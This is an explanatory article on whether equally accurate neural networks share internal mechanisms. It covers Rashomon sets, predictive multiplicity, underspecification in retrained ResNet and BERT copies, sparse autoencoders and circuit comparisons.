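# Rashomon sets, underspecification and the universality hypothesis: does explaining one neural network explain others?

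## Training runs, features and circuits

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on examples and changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and its loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and about 0.69 if it was 0.5. The initial weights and usually the order of the examples are chosen at random, and a single number, called the seed, fixes these choices.

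Two networks trained with the same design, data and procedure, but different random seeds, typically score about equally on a test set, even though their weights are quite different. Suppose a researcher works out how the first network arrives at its answers, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. Does that explanation also apply to the second network? Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that an analysis of a small model could replace the much more demanding analysis of a large one, if researchers could first show that the two work alike.

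### Weights, mechanism and function

Two networks can "work alike" in several senses. The strictest is that they have the same weights. Networks trained from different seeds almost never do, but the difference need not matter. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, changes the list of weights without changing the computation. The loosest sense is that two networks have the same input–output function, meaning that they give the same output for every possible input. Sharing a mechanism, the internal computation by which a network turns an input into an output, is stricter than sharing a function but looser than sharing weights.

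Sun and Toneva built neural networks that behave almost identically but use different mechanisms. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. One can sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, …, 10, or look for duplicates, since every entry is a number from 1 to 10 and a list of ten without repeats must include them all. Sun and Toneva wrote six such procedures by hand as neural networks, four that sort and two that count, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks reached at least 96% accuracy, so one cannot tell from accuracy which of them sort.

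Equal accuracy is an even weaker condition than equal function. Two networks can both get 84% of held-out examples right and fail on different ones. Held-out examples come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes training Google's language model BERT further 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. Held-out accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, yet an average pair of these networks agreed on only 93.1% of the labels. Accuracy varied far more on sentences unlike the training data. When tested on whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", and on similar swaps, some networks were never right and the best was right 66% of the time. *Behavioral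 Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) similarly reported that networks with different training histories, matched on accuracy, still disagreed on about 3% of individual predictions.

### The parts of a network

A network computes in layers, each taking the output of earlier layers as input. The simplest unit in a layer is the neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the results. In a common design, it then replaces a negative total with zero. The final number is the neuron's activation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found one that detects cars. Its weights make it respond to wheels in the lower part of its field of view and to car windows in the upper part.

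Transformers, now the standard design for language models, have attention heads as well as neurons. A head moves information from one position in a text to another. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers have studied ever since, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A few of these 144 heads copy a name from earlier in a sentence to the position where the model predicts the next word.

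The representation of an input is the pattern of activations a layer produces for it. A layer of 512 neurons gives a list of 512 numbers for each token, which can be treated as a point in a space of 512 dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in that space. The further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. Sometimes the direction coincides with a single neuron, as with the car detector. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet. It is active on both mentions and pictures of the bridge.

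A circuit is a subset of a network's components and their connections that carries out a particular task. For example, the wheel detectors, the window detectors and the weights that connect them to the car neuron form a small circuit. Olah and colleagues treated features as the parts of a circuit. Work on language models often uses coarser parts, such as whole attention heads, and the choice of parts affects how similar two networks look.

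None of this yet establishes that a network uses a feature, because an activation may correlate with some property of the text and have no effect on the output. Researchers therefore use interventions, changing an internal activation and observing what happens to the output. One intervention is to turn a feature up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a model with its Golden Gate Bridge feature set to high strength. Asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Another intervention, the knockout, replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs.

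A third kind, the interchange intervention, copies activations from a run on one input (the donor) into a run on another. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, applied it to 30 small networks that read strings of zeros and ones and report, with perfect accuracy, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. They copied the activations of a few of a network's six hidden units from the donor run and checked whether the final answer was the one implied by the donor run. The smallest group of units that passed this check more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. We can't tell from these counts alone whether the networks use different mechanisms or one mechanism spread over more or fewer units, because the answer depends on how finely one describes a mechanism.

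### Sparse autoencoders

The single neuron would be the most convenient unit of explanation, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

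A layer of two neurons is enough to show how that could work. It could record three properties of a text (French, computer code, recipes) as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). For a French text, the layer might hold the values (2, 0). Taking the dot product of these values with each arrow gives 2, −1 and −1, and setting the negative numbers to zero leaves only French, at the right strength. If a text contains one unit each of French and code, the layer holds (0.5, 0.87), and the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right properties but at half their strength. The scheme works well as long as few properties occur together. However, the first neuron alone is a poor guide to which properties a text has, because all three change its value.

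Superposition may not be the only reason neurons have more than one meaning. Bricken and colleagues analysed a model with one on–off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in just one context, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two, the model can always narrow the next token down to two options, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training to reduce the loss favours a neuron with two meanings.

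Bricken and colleagues, and independently Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, turned to the sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find better units than neurons. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, takes the activations x and computes a strength fᵢ(x) for every entry i in the dictionary, with negative values set to zero. The list of strengths is the sparse code, so called because nearly all of them are zero for any given input. The second half, the decoder, holds one direction dᵢ for each entry and adds the directions up in proportion to their strengths:

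x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here b is a constant offset and x̂ is the reconstruction. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between x and x̂. Training lowers the sum of this error and a penalty on the total of the strengths, weighted by a coefficient, with the directions kept at unit length. The penalty is needed because, with more directions than neurons, there are infinitely many ways to rebuild the same activations, and the penalty favours those that use few directions at a time. Researchers do not specify which properties the SAE should find; they inspect the dictionary afterwards and try to describe what each entry responds to.

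Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 entries for a layer of 512 neurons. One entry responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this entry was active. Setting the entry to zero worsened the model's predictions of Arabic text, which also supports this interpretation. The neuron that matched the entry best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so examining neurons one at a time would have missed the feature.

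Templeton and colleagues then scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the entries were dead, meaning they were never active on a sample of ten million tokens. Later designs have fewer dead entries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that keeps only the most strongly active entries for each input and retrains dead entries on whatever the others fail to reconstruct. With 16 million entries trained on activations from GPT-4, 7% were dead.

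Dictionary entries are best treated as candidates for a network's features. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. An SAE also has its own seed, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that SAEs trained from different seeds share only some of their entries. When researchers use SAEs to compare two networks, some of the differences they find will therefore come from the SAEs themselves.

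### The indirect-object task

Several experiments that compare circuits across networks use the same small task, indirect-object identification. The model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". The task suits this work because the answer is a single token, a simple procedure solves it, and researchers can generate any number of sentences by changing the names, places and objects in templates.

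Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and looked for the circuit behind it in GPT-2 small. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, although the right name's probability averaged only 49%, because other continuations are also possible. Scores depend on what counts as success. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports about 80% for the same model, presumably under a stricter rule.

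According to Wang and colleagues, the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use that signal to steer a third group, the name movers, away from "John", so that they copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. One class, the backup name movers, does little until a researcher knocks out the regular name movers, and then it starts copying the name in their place. An intervention can therefore change the mechanism under study. Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit failed their hardest test of completeness.

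He and colleagues used this task to study a case close to that of the two networks that differ only in their seed. They compared five models with GPT-2 small's design, trained by one recipe from five seeds, which all choose the right name between 98.9% and 99.8% of the time. For the interchange, they used pairs of sentences that differ only in which name is repeated, and copied the outputs of selected heads at the last token from one sentence's run into the other's. They looked for the smallest number of heads that would switch the model's answer. Two heads are enough in every model to switch it more than 90% of the time. At 95%, two of the five models need a third head. In four models the best pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10, and in the fifth the layers are 8 and 9.

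### Two views

A Rashomon set is all models in a given class whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best achievable loss. One view holds that a good score doesn't determine a model's mechanism, because this set can contain models that rely on different variables and compute in different ways. On this view, extending an explanation of one model to another requires separate evidence.

The other view, the universality hypothesis, is that analogous features and circuits form in different networks trained on similar tasks. If it is correct, much of what researchers learn by analyzing one network would also apply to the others.

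## The view that accuracy does not fix the mechanism: Rashomon sets

Leo Breiman (2001) named the problem of many equally good models in an essay on what he called the two cultures of statistics. One culture assumes a fairly simple equation for how nature produces the data, fits it and reads off which variables matter. The other treats nature's process as a black box and aims only for accurate predictions. Breiman objected that two statisticians in the first culture could fit different equations to the same data, pass all the usual checks and come away with different pictures of nature's mechanism.

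Rashomon sets are named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four people give very different testimony about the same violent incident. Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" to describe how a class of functions often contains many different equations with about the same minimum error.

Breiman's simplest example was choosing variables for a regression. With 30 candidates there are about 140,000 ways to pick five, and many of the resulting equations will usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. He illustrated this with three equations that use 14 different variables between them. Only variable 8 appears twice, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. For decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes-or-no questions, removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error.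 Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three input variables, changing only the random initial weights. The runs ended in 32 distinct minima with about equal test error, and each gave a different picture of the data.

Breiman used "mechanism" to mean the process in the world that generated the data, whereas interpretability researchers use it to mean the computation inside the model. The two senses are connected because if one model's output depends on a variable that another does not use, the models cannot be computing their answers in the same way. But two models can depend on the same variables and still process them differently.

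### Defining the set

Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, gives the definition in its usual form. Let F be a class of models, D a dataset, L the loss, and L* the lowest loss that any model in F achieves on D. The Rashomon set for a tolerance ε is

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f, D) ≤ L* + ε}

The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of F. Size means the number of models if the class is finite, and something like volume in parameter space if it is continuous. The set and the ratio both depend on the analyst's choice of class, loss and tolerance, so the dataset alone doesn't determine them.

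A small example shows how such a set arises. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.99. They could be two slightly careless measurements of the same person's height. Let the outcome y equal x₁ plus independent noise of variance 1, and consider models that predict

w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

The prediction misses y by the noise plus (1 − w)(x₁ − x₂). The variance of x₁ − x₂ is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02, so the expected squared error is 1 + 0.02(1 − w)². The best model has w = 1 and a loss of 1. With a tolerance of 0.02, every w from 0 to 2 is in the Rashomon set.

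At w = 0 the model does not use x₁, and at w = 2 it doubles x₁ and subtracts x₂. The question of how much x₁ matters therefore has no single answer, even in an example with only two variables and one adjustable number. The models also make different predictions on unusual inputs. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, which almost never happens in these data, the models with w = 0, 1 and 2 predict −1, 1 and 3.

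### How much good models rely on a variable

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extend that question to the whole Rashomon set. They first measure how much a single model relies on a variable. They scramble the variable by giving each case another case's value, which removes its information about the outcome but preserves its overall distribution. Model reliance is the loss after scrambling divided by the loss before. A value of 1 means that the variable does not improve the model's predictions, and a value of 2 means that scrambling it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the Rashomon set.

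In the example above, reliance on x₁ is 1 for w = 0, 3 for w = 1 and about 8.8 for w = 2, so the range is 1 to 8.8. Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which swaps values of x₁ only between cases with the same x₂. It measures how much a model depends on information in x₁ that x₂ doesn't also carry, and its range here is 1 to about 1.08. The good models therefore differ greatly in how much they use x₁ but only slightly on the conditional measure, because none of them gets much from x₁ that x₂ couldn't have supplied.

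Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They could not inspect the proprietary tool, so they studied models that predict its violent-recidivism score, using data on 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They set the tolerance at about 10% of the loss. Reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61.

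Some good models in this class ignore race and sex, while the loss of others would rise by as much as 56% without them. But the two ranges don't overlap, so every good model relies more on age, priors and the type of charge than on race and sex. The one reference model that Fisher and colleagues trained had a reliance of 1.09 on race and sex and 2.78 on the other variables, but those two numbers alone can't show how much reliance varies among good models. Extending the result to COMPAS itself requires the further assumption that the class contains a good model that relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does.

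### Conflicting predictions

Models that rely on different variables may still give most people the same prediction. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) therefore measures disagreement in predictions. It compares a baseline classifier with all competitors whose error rate is at most ε higher. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction differs from the baseline's under at least one competitor. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions change when a single competitor replaces the baseline. Ambiguity is never smaller than discrepancy, and it can be larger because different competitors can change the predictions for different people.

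Marx and colleagues found a competing model whose error rate was within one percentage point of the baseline's but which contradicted the baseline on 17% of individuals. Because the labels are binary, exactly one of the two models is right when they disagree. The competitor must therefore correct nearly as many mistakes as it introduces, but the overall error rates don't show these changes.

Discrepancy is a maximum, and Marx and colleagues searched for the competing model that would disagree most. An ordinary alternative model may disagree much less. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) makes this objection. It argues that the overlap between good models' predictions is what matters, and that even many distinct good models may conflict far less than worst-case analysis suggests. McCoy and colleagues' BERT networks disagreed on about 7% of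 labels on average, which is closer to what a user would see in practice.

Accuracy also limits how often two models can disagree. Two classifiers can disagree on a case only if at least one is wrong, so two models with 1% error can disagree on at most 2% of cases from the same source, while two with 35% error could disagree on up to 70%. Large conflicts in prediction therefore arise in problems that nobody can predict well, such as reoffending. Sun and Toneva's sorting and counting networks show that this limit doesn't apply to mechanisms.

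### Counting the good trees

For most model classes, researchers can only sample the Rashomon set or put bounds on it. In *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) listed every member for one useful class. Their algorithm, TreeFARMS, scores a tree by its error rate plus a penalty λ for each leaf, an end point where the tree gives its answer. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf improves the score only if it lowers the error rate by more than one percentage point. The Rashomon set contains all trees whose score is within a chosen percentage of the best.

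Checking every tree is impractical because even with ten yes-or-no features and at most four questions in a row, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ of them. TreeFARMS builds trees piece by piece and calculates a lower bound on the score each unfinished tree could reach, where lower scores are better. Suppose the best score is 0.30 and the tolerance is 10%, so the threshold is 0.33. If the finished leaves of a partial tree already add 0.34 to the score, no extension can bring it under the threshold, so the algorithm discards the tree and all its extensions. It can tighten the bound by looking for people with identical features but different outcomes, since any tree must misclassify some of them.

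Xin and colleagues ran TreeFARMS on public records of 6,907 people from the COMPAS dataset to predict who would be arrested within two years. With a leaf penalty (λ) of 0.01 and a tolerance of 10%, their running time and rate of discovery imply about 265,000 trees. The same calculation gives about 81,000 for a dataset of 10,459 credit records from the scoring company FICO. A dataset of congressional votes had one tree, even at a tolerance of 15%. These counts are sensitive to the settings. Halving the leaf penalty and raising the tolerance to 15% increased the COMPAS count to 10¹² trees.

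How much these trees differ depends on the dataset. On Monk2, a small benchmark, the good trees began with a variety of questions, and the ten best had diverse structures. On a survey about whether drivers would accept a coupon for a bar, the same two features were the most important for all the good trees, and both recorded how often a person went to bars. The models in a large Rashomon set can therefore still have some things in common, and listing them is the surest way to find out what they share.

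The experiment also shows that standard training methods find only a small part of the set. In the time that TreeFARMS took on COMPAS, random forests (a method that grows many trees on random variations of the data) found only about 200 of the 265,000 trees, and the other standard methods found fewer. A handful of training runs can miss most of the good models, so agreement among them is weak evidence that all good models agree. But most members of a Rashomon set may be models that no standard training procedure would return. The universality hypothesis is about networks that training produces, so the existence of other good solutions does not refute it.

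### Where the multiplicity comes from

Whether more data would help depends on why there are many good models. Parikh sorts the causes into statistical, structural and procedural ones.

Statistical multiplicity comes from noise and limited samples, and it vanishes as data accumulate. In the earlier example, the model with w = 0 is truly 0.02 worse than the one with w = 1. If the variables are normally distributed, the standard error of that difference is about 0.03 with 100 cases, so the data can't reliably separate the two models. With about 800 cases, the difference is twice its standard error. The Rashomon set for ε = 0.02 remains because the tolerance hasn't changed, but an analyst no longer has a reason to treat its members as tied.

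Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove structural multiplicity. If x₁ and x₂ were perfectly correlated, every w would give exactly the same loss, and choosing between values of w would require new data in which x₁ and x₂ were not perfectly correlated. Unmeasured variables cause a similar problem. When an unrecorded illness influences both who takes a drug and who recovers, observational records are compatible with a range of effects of the drug, and narrowing that range requires an experiment or an extra assumption.

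Parikh also counts non-convexity (the loss having several separate low points) as structural. Some of these low points differ only in the order of their neurons. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so counting weight settings would greatly exaggerate the number of mechanisms.

Procedural multiplicity comes from the modeller's choices of where training starts, when it stops, and which models the class allows. Better algorithms or a broader class could reduce it in principle. Restricting the class can enlarge the Rashomon set if it excludes the true relationship, because many approximations may then be about equally poor. It can also shrink the set if it keeps the true relationship and excludes rivals. Parikh acknowledges that, in practice, multiplicity is hard to attribute cleanly to one source. For example, two seeds may lead to different networks because the optimiser missed a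 single best solution or because there were several to find.

Rashomon sets tend to be small when there is plenty of data relative to the complexity of the models, there is little noise, and the model class contains the true relationship. They also tend to shrink when a complicated rule determines the labels without randomness, because few simple models then approximate the rule well enough.

That last condition matters for neural networks. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, classes computer vision and language as non-noisy problems, because an image that contains a chair always contains a chair, and suggests that the Rashomon effect may be weaker there. The argument fits image labels better than language models. Rudin defines a noisy problem as one where the outcome is random given the input, and the next word of a text usually is. Even an ideal model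 could not predict with certainty how "John gave the drink to" continues. Based on noise alone, we would therefore expect a sizeable Rashomon set for next-token prediction, although the enormous training sets tend to shrink it.

### A simple model among the many

Breiman concluded that simplicity and accuracy conflict, a problem he called the Occam dilemma. Single decision trees were easy to read but predicted only moderately well, while random forests predicted very well but were nearly impossible to read. Cynthia Rudin, Lesia Semenova and their colleagues have since used the Rashomon effect to argue that this conflict does not arise on many problems.

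Their argument, as Rudin presents it, is geometric. Suppose the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball of functions, meaning every function within some distance of a central one. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones, as a smooth curve can approximate a wiggly one. If the ball is big enough, it includes such a simple function, which is accurate because everything in the Rashomon set is. If the set contains several separate balls of this size, it contains several simple models. The argument works only when the simple class can approximate the complex one, so it does not guarantee a simple, accurate model for every problem.

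Noise makes the first condition more likely to hold. With noisier data, the loss varies more from sample to sample, so complicated models do worse on new data. Modellers respond by moving to simpler model classes, where a larger fraction of the models perform about equally well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong, Semenova and colleagues, 2024) reports proofs, for specific cases, that noisy processes tend to produce large Rashomon sets. It also reports a correlation between large sets and the existence of simple, accurate models.

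The practical evidence comes from noisy problems. When Rudin tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from records dating back to the 1880s, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), had reported similar results in a reply to Breiman's essay. All the models with 27 to 36 variables performed equally well in his tests, and a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights.

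Breiman's comparisons partly fit this account. On diabetes records, where prediction is hard, a forest had an error rate of 24.2% and a single tree 25.3%. On recognising printed letters, where each image has a definite answer, the forest's error rate was 3.4% and the tree's 12.4%. A dataset on types of glass fits less well, because errors were common there too but the forest still did clearly better, at 22.0% against 30.4%. Rudin would add that Breiman's trees came from a 1984 algorithm that does not search for the best tree, so a single tree can be more accurate than these were.

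A large Rashomon set is more helpful for choosing a model to deploy than for understanding a network already in use. It may contain a readable model, such as a short decision tree, that is as accurate as the network. The tree can then replace the network, but its rules need not describe how the network computes. The larger the Rashomon set, the weaker the grounds for assuming that they do.

### How far the evidence reaches

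Most of these results concern tables with a few dozen columns or fewer, and small classes of models such as sparse trees and regressions. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) extended this work somewhat, to models that predict a car's actions from the objects around it. The study trained 100 boosted-tree models, all within 2% of one another in performance, and 116 graph neural networks (networks that take objects and their relations as input), of which 32 came within 5% of the best. Explanations of which features mattered in the same scene differed significantly between models of equal quality. The inputs were still ready-made descriptions such as "close" or "far", whereas a vision network has to build its own features from pixels.

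Model reliance, ambiguity and discrepancy depend only on a model's inputs and outputs, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways would get identical scores on all three. The classical work makes a strong case that good models can differ in which variables they use and whom they misclassify, but it doesn't measure how much models that behave the same differ in their internal computations. Its measures would not detect the differences that He and colleagues found inside their parity networks.

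No one can yet list the Rashomon set of a large network. Fisher and colleagues described computing model class reliance for neural networks as an open problem, and in 2026 Parikh still counted how to describe such sets efficiently among the field's unanswered questions. Still, there is reason to expect these sets to be varied. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, argues that the Rashomon effect is even more pronounced in model families with many more degrees of freedom. This is compatible with Rudin's point that simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios, because the ratio measures the share of good models in a class, and a richer class can have a smaller share but still contain far more of them. Researchers who study deep networks have had to work with samples. They retrain the same network and test whether the copies behave differently on new kinds of data, and they call such differences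 underspecification.

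## The same view in deep learning: underspecification

The founding study of underspecification is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). It calls a training pipeline underspecified if the pipeline could return many models with equally good held-out performance. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently outside the held-out data, because users can't tell from the held-out score which model they have. Underspecification concerns only the models that a given pipeline could return, so it challenges the universality hypothesis more directly than a large Rashomon set does.

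Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two adjustable numbers. β is the rate at which an infected person infects others while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine this difference but not β and D themselves. For example, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day. But in the model, infections peak at about 15% of the population in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of D they started from.

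### Shared defects and arbitrary ones

A network can also fail outside its test set because of a structural conflict between the training data and its intended use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show, so a model needs the marks to get the best possible held-out score. Every high-scoring model from this pipeline would share the defect, whatever its random seed.

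In an underspecified pipeline, some equally accurate models lack the defect, and whether training finds one of them depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Removing a structural defect lowers the held-out score, but a developer can in principle remove a defect due to underspecification without lowering that score, by adding a requirement that selects among the equally accurate models.

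### Retraining and stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues tested whether a pipeline is underspecified by retraining the same network several times, usually changing only the seed. They confirmed that the copies performed almost equally well on held-out data, then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check for a particular weakness. Some stress tests score subgroups separately, some use data from a changed source, and others compare inputs that differ in one respect. A wide spread in the copies' stress-test results suggests underspecification, provided it is more than chance variation and the held-out score doesn't predict it.

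For image classification, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger collection. All the BiT copies shared one pretraining run, a long first phase of training on general data, and differed only in fine-tuning, a shorter second phase on the task of interest. One stress test, ImageNet-C, distorts the ordinary test images, and another, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

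| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Two ResNet-50 copies picked at random would typically differ by nearly three points on pixelated images, compared with about a tenth of a point on ordinary ones. Scores on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the distorted ones. However, pixelation lowered the average copy's score by 56 points, so most of the drop was common to all 50 copies and only a small part was due to the seed.

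On ObjectNet, the differences in accuracy were small but larger than chance would explain (p = 0.002). Pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different labels to 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same categories. Part of this increase comes from the lower accuracy on ObjectNet, which leaves more room for disagreement.

The evidence from medical imaging is weaker. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four familiar camera types but not for the new one. For ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions, D'Amour and colleagues compared the spread in accuracy within each of four skin types with what chance would produce. The spread was larger than expected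 for only one type (p = 0.03), and four independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 11% of the time. They called this analysis exploratory.

For language, they pretrained the large version of BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times per task. On one task, rating how similar two sentences are, the 100 copies matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The stress test compared how similar each copy rated "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking" to a sentence such as "a doctor is walking". The correlation between this gap and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across copies. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the corresponding correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Copies from the same pretraining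 run tended to resemble one another, so fine-tuning wasn't the only source of the differences.

The last case was a network that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 copies, with five seeds for each of three designs, and their scores on the main performance measure ranged from 34.6 to 36.6 out of 100. They then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and the copies' scores spread further apart. These changes reversed many decisions in two copies that differed only in their seed, but the decisions reversed in one copy were mostly for different patients or times than those reversed in the other. In a preliminary test, a network trained without time stamps did just as well on held-out data, so a network could reach the same performance without relying on the time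 of day.

D'Amour and colleagues mostly changed only seeds, so they regarded their results as an underestimate of how much models can vary. Developers also make arbitrary choices about learning rates, batch sizes and data formats, which could lead to even more varied models.

### One hundred BERTs

A year earlier, McCoy and colleagues had found one of the largest differences of this kind. The accuracy of their 100 networks ranged from 0% to 66% on sentences that swap subject and object. These sentences come from HANS, a test set designed to catch networks that use shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This shortcut often works on the ordinary test set, where all 100 networks got the same 6,526 of 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

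HANS has 30 kinds of examples, and the networks performed similarly on most of them. The large differences were mostly on pairs of sentences that share words but differ in meaning. For instance, "the judge behind the manager saw the doctors" doesn't imply "the doctors saw the manager", and the networks' accuracy on examples like this ranged from 4% to 76%.

All 100 networks failed on one kind. Between 96% and 100% of the time, they judged that a sentence like "the senators were helped by the managers" implies "the senators helped the managers". This shared defect need not be a structural conflict, because all the networks started from the same pretrained BERT. They may have inherited a defect that an equally accurate network from another pretraining run would lack. Agreement between networks that share most of their training is weak evidence that the data require a behaviour.

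### From different behaviour to different mechanisms

Two networks that give different outputs for the same input must differ internally, but the difference can be small. Suppose a network uses two features to classify whether one sentence implies another. W is +1 if the sentences share their words and −1 if they don't, and G is +1 if the grammar supports the implication and −1 if it doesn't. The network answers "implies" if aW + bG is positive. When W and G agree, a network with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 gives the same answer as one with a = 0.4 and b = 0.6. When the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, W is +1 and G is −1, so the totals are 0.2 and −0.2. The first network gets every such pair wrong and the second gets every one right, although they compute the same features and differ in only two weights.

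A large gap on a stress test can therefore come from a small internal difference. The reverse is also possible, as Sun and Toneva showed with their sorting and counting networks.

There is some evidence that McCoy and colleagues' networks differ by more than a pair of weights. In the example above, averaging the two networks' weights gives a = b = 0.5, which still works whenever W and G agree. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the BERTs fall into two groups, which lie in separate basins of the loss. Basins are regions of weight settings with low loss, and the loss rises on the way from one to another. The two groups matched almost exactly the split between networks that did relatively well on the difficult word-overlap sentences and those that failed badly. But a rise in loss between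 two networks doesn't by itself show that they use different algorithms, because the loss can also rise between a network and a copy of it with the neurons reordered.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) allowed for the reordering of neurons when they studied such barriers. They added a small box to images from CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, and the box's position indicated the category. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, and their accuracy fell sharply when its position was random. Networks trained on images without boxes were unaffected. Lubana and colleagues found no straight path of low loss between the two kinds of network, even after matching up their neurons, but they found simple curved ones. They conjectured that two good networks must rely on different properties of the input if no straight path of low loss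 connects them even after such matching.

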